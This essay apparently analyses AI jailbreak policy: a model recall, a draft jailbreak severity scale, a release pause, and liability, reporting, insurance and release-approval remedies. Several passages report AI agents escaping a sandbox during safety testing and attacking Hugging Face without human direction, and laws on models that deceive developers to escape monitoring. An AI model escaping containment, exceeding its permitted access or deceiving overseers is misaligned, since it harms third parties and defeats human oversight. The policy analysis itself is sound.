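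The possibility of another recall gives developers a reason to prevent jailbreaks that would mostly hurt strangers. But the June order was poorly suited to this purpose because it recalled Fable, one of only two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's July tests (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). The threat of a recall improves safeguards most when developers can avoid a recall by improving them. If a minor jailbreak can trigger the recall of a well-protected model, developers may conclude that good relations with officials matter more than better safeguards.

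### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute persuaded Anthropic that governments and developers needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for one by comparing jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities. Nobody will ever eliminate software vulnerabilities, so security teams use a scoring system called CVSS to help decide which to fix first. Jailbreaks seem equally permanent, and developers need to prioritize them too.

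In July Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level.

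| What the score measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

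The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor may then raise the level but never lower it, for example if a narrow jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing discovery. But a developer that rates its own jailbreaks still chooses the four scores, and it can give a low score for capability gain at the start. Anderson found that software evaluations worked badly when the vendor chose and paid the evaluator. An independent assessor would probably do more than this ban to prevent developers from understating severity.

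By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Its capability gain would then be zero, and the jailbreak that led to the recall would rank at the bottom of the scale. That ranking is reasonable if Anthropic's account is right, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote the first draft of the rules. The scale could also work against Anthropic, because it would make it hard for the company to call a published, universal jailbreak minor if it gave experts new abilities on the first try.

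The scale also covers only part of AI misuse. Anthropic's hacking classifiers aren't meant to stop scams that don't involve malware, although scams cause most of the AI-related losses that the FBI can count.

### When other models catch up

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, would have scored highly. A jailbreak used to find it today would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. The score falls because "the baseline moved", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

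A software flaw's base score in the standard CVSS system doesn't change over time, so a severe flaw keeps its high score even after attackers have easier ways in. A CJS level, by contrast, can fall while the danger is growing. Suppose only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, and 100 criminals jailbreak it to find them. A year later, five models will find such flaws for anyone who asks, and 10,000 criminals use those models. The original jailbreak now scores zero, although a hundred times as many criminals are attacking.

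Danger can also grow in small steps. If each new model, when jailbroken, lets attackers do 20 percent more damage than they could with the best alternative, and rivals soon match it, then after ten such models attackers can do about six times as much damage. Nobody would have reported a severe jailbreak, because each one added only modestly to what was already available.

Anthropic's approach has a good defence. Once five models offer the same ability, fixing a jailbreak in one of them will barely inconvenience criminals and may well hurt defenders, who need the same ability to find flaws in their own software. A developer deciding what to work on next should therefore ask how much difference a fix would make, which capability gain roughly measures.

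This defence works for a single developer but not for the whole industry. If five developers have the same weakness, each can truthfully say that fixing its own model would achieve little, even though fixing all five might achieve a lot. They are in much the same position as the shops that wouldn't adopt 3D Secure alone. If "existing tools" include other developers' models, a developer whose model is easily jailbroken can also lower the severity scores of its rivals' jailbreaks.

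This problem is hard to see in the Log4Shell example, where the baseline moved partly because scanners now detect the flaw and owners of affected programs have had years to patch. When a capability gain disappears only because another company has released an equally dangerous model, defenders may not have adapted at all. A lower score can therefore mean either that people are safer or that attackers have more models to choose from. One remedy would be to publish a second figure showing how much damage attackers could do with the jailbroken model, regardless of what other tools they had. Developers could use the CJS level to set priorities, while governments tracked whether the second figure was rising.

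Other developers have since taken up the idea of a common scale. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale should at least make the next dispute with a government easier to follow, though an industry body has the same reason as Anthropic to prefer a lenient scale.

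### Anthropic pauses new releases

In late November Anthropic itself decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

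Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Some reports confused this with the release pause. The training delay has a target date in January and is meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, while the release pause depends on the classifiers. Neither affects models customers can already use; Rojas (2026) notes this about the training delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

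The release pause is stronger evidence than the June recall that a developer will give up sales to prevent misuse, because no government ordered the pause. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back for four months. But caution may also be in Anthropic's own interest. It had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before announcing the pause, and another recall would have been expensive for its new shareholders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

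Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such decisions also put pressure on rivals. When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for jailbreaks if skilled researchers care about them. But it does little for people harmed by misuse if a rival wins more customers by releasing its model first.

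### Tolerance with a limit

The industry seems to have formalised its tolerance of jailbreaks in these events rather than abandoned it. Officials first demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak, but within three weeks they had accepted one whose developer says more jailbreaks are inevitable. The severity scale then gave developers a way to explain why they might leave some jailbreaks unfixed. The November pause set a limit to this tolerance, at least for Anthropic, which wouldn't release a more capable model with its existing classifiers.

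The limit is much less definite than those in older industries. Google tells bulk email senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3 percent, and senders can check their rate. Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough, and Lutnick can decide that circumstances have changed. *Fable 6*, a later post on LessWrong, describes the approval of new models as still ad hoc after the settlement.

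How the pause ends will show how firm Anthropic's limit is. The limit will have held if Anthropic releases its next model after showing that the classifiers miss fewer attacks without blocking more legitimate requests. It will have failed if Anthropic releases the model with much the same classifiers because a competitor has released an equally capable model. Anthropic could then say, perhaps correctly, that a jailbreak of its own model would give attackers little they didn't already have. Johnson reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that Anthropic won't hold back while competitors overtake it.

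## Liability, reporting duties and release rules as remedies

Anthropic both sets and judges the standard its classifiers must meet before its November pause can end. A law could be firmer, but the right law depends on why misuse continues. If developers neglect safeguards because other people suffer the harm, a government can make the developers pay for it. If nobody outside a company knows how much misuse there is, the government can require reports. If competition pushes every company to release models early, or a single failure could be ruinous, the government may have to set standards or approve models before release.

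### Careless developers and careful ones

A *liability rule* is a law or contract term that determines who pays when a security failure causes a loss. Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it should prevent. Suppose a classifier would cost $2 million a year and prevent scams that cost victims $5 million. Under that test, a developer that left it out would be negligent and would owe the victims their losses. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

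Negligence and strict liability would both lead the developer to buy the classifier. But suppose scams costing another $3 million still get through. The careful developer owes nothing for them under negligence, but owes the full $3 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives it a reason to look for better defences, or to stop selling a product that does more harm than good.

The difference between negligence and strict liability matters for jailbreaks because some developers' safeguards are much stronger than others'. A court could reasonably call a developer negligent for leaving out defences its rivals use. It could hardly call the best-protected developers negligent, since nobody knows how to build a model that experts can't jailbreak. Negligence liability can therefore push the weakest developers to match the strongest, but only strict liability rewards research into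 better defences than any developer has now.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that a key advantage of liability over other remedies is that it deals directly with the externality. It also leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, who usually knows more about them than a regulator. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think *tort law*, the law on compensating people for wrongs, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

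### What victims can claim now

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply strict liability to software, including AI systems, by treating it as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If an AI agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and deletes a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of recovering them even if the developer had tested the agent thoroughly.

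The directive does much less about misuse. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A pensioner who sends savings to a scammer would have no claim under it. The victim of a sexual deepfake might have one, because the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some other claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents.

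American states moved away from liability after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later bills focused more on transparency. For instance, victims cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. They can still sue under ordinary tort law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to use older laws against OpenAI, which he sued on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of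 its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also objects to the externalities, arguing that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

Bonta, who is suing OpenAI on behalf of California, wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the other labs do have the same problem, that is a better argument for suing them too than for leaving OpenAI alone.

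A win for California might still do little about misuse, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. When a scammer jailbreaks a chatbot, the developer can argue that the scammer caused the loss. A court might still hold the developer responsible if the crime was foreseeable, but the victim would have a harder case to prove.

Members of Congress have proposed new liability rules, none of which is law. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they take an AI developer to court (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That rule fits the attack on Hugging Face very well, but it seems to leave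 out cases where a model does exactly what a scammer asked.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants regulation to leave existing liability intact, so that a developer can't avoid a lawsuit just by following the rules. But he would hold companies liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, a standard of negligence rather than strict liability. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

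Even a strict rule doesn't help a victim who can't tell which model helped the criminal. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug couldn't tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. The same rule would compensate victims of AI scams but give developers weak incentives to prevent them, because a developer with a fifth of the market would save only $2 by preventing $10 of harm. In the earlier example, a firm that bore a fifth of the loss spent nothing on protection.

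### Losses too large to pay

Liability can't cost a company more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion sells a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would lose at most $100 billion, so it counts only a tenth of the harm when deciding how much to spend on prevention. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this *judgment-proof problem* in 1986.

Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster, saving society $500 million a year on average. The table shows how much the developer would save each year by adopting it, if a court would consider the safeguard part of reasonable care.

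| Rule | Developer able to pay $1 trillion | Developer worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500 million | $50 million |
| Negligence | $1 billion | $100 million |

The savings are larger under negligence because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. At $80 million a year, the $100 billion developer will buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. At $300 million, it won't buy the safeguard under either rule, although society would still gain.

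Strict liability is better at encouraging research, while negligence works better when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Small developers reach that limit at much lower levels of harm. A start-up worth $10 million can pay only a hundredth of a $1 billion loss, so it takes only that share into account. A large company could put itself in the same position by selling a risky product through a small subsidiary.

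### Punishing near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could pay only $100 billion of the disaster's cost, the unpaid $900 billion would average $90 million a year. Since an accident happens about once in ten years, courts would have to award $900 million in punitive damages for each one to make up the difference. The developer would then expect to pay $101 million a year, exactly the average harm its model does, and it could afford every payment except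 the full cost of the disaster.

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimated chance of a disaster. The punitive damages would be $9 billion if a judge put that chance at 1 in 1,000, but $90 million at 1 in 100,000, and nobody has records that could settle which estimate is right. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the victim's compensation. The punitive damages in this example are 90 times the compensation, so judges might strike them down even if they accepted the arithmetic.

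A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the $10 million accidents, and so avoid nearly all the damages, without making the disaster any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate warning shots in this way. Weil's answer is to make punitive damages much higher when the measures that prevent a small accident usually make a disaster less likely too.

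Weil also concedes that the proposal can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Hacking probably meets this condition, since attackers break into single companies far more often than they could bring down a power grid. An epidemic might not, because somebody could use a jailbroken model for months to plan a biological attack without injuring anybody, which would leave no victim to sue over a near miss.

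### What insurers will cover

Insurance lets a company pay for more harm than it could afford alone. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's framework, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The required cover would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Many insurers are moving away from covering harm from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI under businesses' general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some other kinds of policy. These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. A firm that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself may choose a safer chatbot, but if the firm goes bankrupt,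 customers harmed by those mistakes could go uncompensated.

Compulsory insurance would put pressure on developers only if better safeguards lowered their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set premiums by revenue and industry, so a developer with poor safeguards would pay the same as a careful rival of equal size. An insurer could instead base the premium partly on how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which outside testers can measure. It still couldn't promise to cover a $1 trillion disaster, because the claim would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

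### Reports that leave out ordinary misuse

Reporting laws should help where governments, insurers and victims lack information that developers have. California's SB 53 has required developers to report some incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The third column covers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

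| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who gets the report | State emergency office | State financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |
| Later summary | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from 2028 | None required |

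California and New York define a reportable incident in the same way. The definition includes death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

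Within seven months, a serious incident fell outside these definitions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the models were undergoing a safety evaluation. No law required an AI developer to tell the public that its models had escaped, although a company whose customer data is stolen in California has to tell the people affected.

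A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, defines an incident more broadly in one respect: it does not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers.

None of these rules would produce a public misuse rate. All the AI-related losses the FBI counted in 2025 add up to less than the $1 billion threshold for a single incident. A jailbreak used by thousands of scammers could go unreported because no single scam would be large enough. The EU code covers a wider range of serious harm, but it also calls for incident reports rather than the share of all requests that were harmful.

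Illinois has added a way to check developers' claims. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legislature could measure the rate of misuse by having auditors read a random sample of each developer's conversations, with names removed, and publish the harmful share using the same definitions for every developer. This would expose some private conversations to strangers and miss very rare misuse. But it would show whether common misuse was growing, and developers couldn't lower their rates by looking less hard for misuse.

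A developer that doesn't look for incidents has little to report under current laws. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face about the attack by its own agents. The fines are also small. New York's start at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of a company the state classes as large.

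### Rules that apply before anybody is hurt

A common standard can stop a race to the bottom. Suppose a regulator in the 3D Secure game fines any shop 1.5 for not adopting the system. If its rival doesn't adopt, a shop gets −1 by adopting and −1.5 by not adopting. If its rival adopts, the shop gets 2 by adopting and 1.5 by not adopting. Adopting is better either way, and once both shops have adopted, neither pays the fine. A mandatory standard for AI safeguards would work the same way if the penalty exceeded what a developer could gain by failing to meet it.

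Current state laws mostly let companies write their own standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can weaken those frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. In September 2026, a coalition including ARI (2026) urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

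Standards and release approval can also help with losses too large for a company to pay, because a regulator can act before the harm happens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared powerful models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed compulsory third-party tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism.

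President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was more modest. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental move towards a greater role for government, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted it to make testing mandatory. The administration has since become stricter in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

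Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Both that act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to test models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

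All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Earlier drafts were less favorable to the states. A September Senate draft would have created a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft federal act could override three state laws on frontier developers.

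In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three are the most relevant to misuse. The other two are mainly about keeping control of AI, though slower progress would also give defenders more time to patch software before attackers had a stronger model.

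A developer that must hire its own auditor can influence the findings by choosing a lenient one, as software vendors could under the Common Criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government tests could be faster and more independent than audits by a new private industry. It also warns that a release rule needs a capable agency to enforce it. If the agency has staff to test only ten models a year and companies submit 25, it must delay most of them or test them badly.

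Whether release approval is worth the delay depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose testing delays a useful model by two months, which costs the public $200 million, and halves the chance that the model causes a $1 trillion disaster. The test is worth $500 million, more than the delay costs, if that chance was 1 in 1,000, but only $5 million if it was 1 in 100,000. People may disagree about release approval only because they estimate this probability differently.

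### Checking who the customer is

Developers can also make misuse harder by asking account holders for proof of identity, banning people who repeatedly try to misuse a model, and offering the most dangerous abilities only to people they have vetted. A handful of companies make the strongest closed models, so access to these models could be a chokepoint, as bank accounts were for spam sellers.

Suppose a criminal needs 50 attempts to get useful help, and the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, so the criminal needs ten accounts. This is a minor nuisance if each account requires only a free email address. If each requires a verified identity that costs $100 on the black market, the ten accounts cost $1,000. That would stop somebody hoping to make $300 from a scam, but not a gang or a foreign intelligence service. Criminals can also steal honest customers' accounts, as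 did the group that used a stolen key to Anthropic's service.

Checking everybody would burden far more honest people than criminals. Suppose a service has 10 million honest users and 1,000 criminals, and its check stops 90 percent of the criminals but wrongly rejects 1 percent of the honest users. The check keeps out 900 criminals and 100,000 honest people. Under tiered access, the developer checks only users who want help with advanced hacking or biology. If 20,000 of those users are honest, it wrongly rejects 200. Tiered access is therefore much easier to defend than an identity check on every chatbot user, provided that the ordinary model can't do the dangerous work.

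The checks have other drawbacks. A developer that stores copies of passports creates a new target for thieves, and people may stop asking about abortion, abuse or their government if they have to give their names. Vetting also favours people whose employer can vouch for them over independent security researchers, who may do as much good as a bank's security team. A small software firm may lose weeks waiting for access that a large competitor already has.

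Identity checks could also make government orders less damaging. If Anthropic had recorded its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable available to Americans in June. But the same records would make it easier for a government to exclude people it merely disliked.

### How remedies can backfire

A developer that is liable for misuse but not for unhelpfulness will block too much. In the earlier classifier example, where blocking an honest request did $1 of damage, the lower threshold was worthwhile only if a missed harmful request did more than $633 of harm. Suppose the developer bears 20 cents of that $1 and the user bears the other 80. If the developer is also liable for all the harm from misuse, it will choose the lower threshold whenever a missed harmful request does more than about $127 of harm. If phishing emails do $200 of harm on average, the developer will choose the lower threshold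 even though the extra honest requests it blocks are worth more in total than the harm it prevents. A standard that limits both missed attacks and false positives can avoid this.

Compliance costs can also protect large companies from competition. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The state laws avoid much of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. However, this exemption means a small company could release a dangerous model with less oversight, and according to SB 53, further legislation may be needed to cover smaller developers.

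Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. A company can benefit from a law that burdens its rivals or from one that barely limits the company itself, so its support for a bill is weak evidence of the bill's quality.

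None of these remedies reaches a model that someone has already downloaded. Users can run an open-weight model without an account that the developer could close, a foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Suppose strict rules stop $100 million of misuse on American models, but 60 percent of it moves to models the rules don't cover. The rules then prevent $40 million of harm, and they are worth having only if they cost less than that. This shift is a good reason to concentrate the rules on abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, but it doesn't justify having no rules, since nobody expects every user to switch.

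Governments may also respond to the wrong failures. The June order recalled one of the best-protected models, while California's reporting law missed the July attack. Amodei admits that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In autumn 2026 American politicians were reacting mostly to models that had escaped their developers' control. Jacobs and the ARI coalition cited such incidents, and Bonta sued over one. Such escapes are a serious danger, but a law designed around them could leave developers almost as willing to tolerate jailbreaks, scams and deepfakes as before.

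| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to strangers | Externality | Merchants' liability for counterfeit cards | Victims often can't trace the model |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Losses a company couldn't pay | None close | Some disasters give no warning |
| Compulsory insurance | Losses a company couldn't pay | Cyber insurance | Premiums may ignore safeguards |
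| Incident reports | Hidden information | Data breach laws | Small harms fall below the threshold |
| Standards and audits | Race to the bottom | Google's rules for bulk email | Companies may choose lenient auditors |
| Release approval | Rare, ruinous losses | Aircraft certification | Regulators may lack staff or judgment |
| Account checks and tiered access | Cheap, anonymous attempts | Banks that dropped spam sellers | Loss of privacy, stolen accounts |
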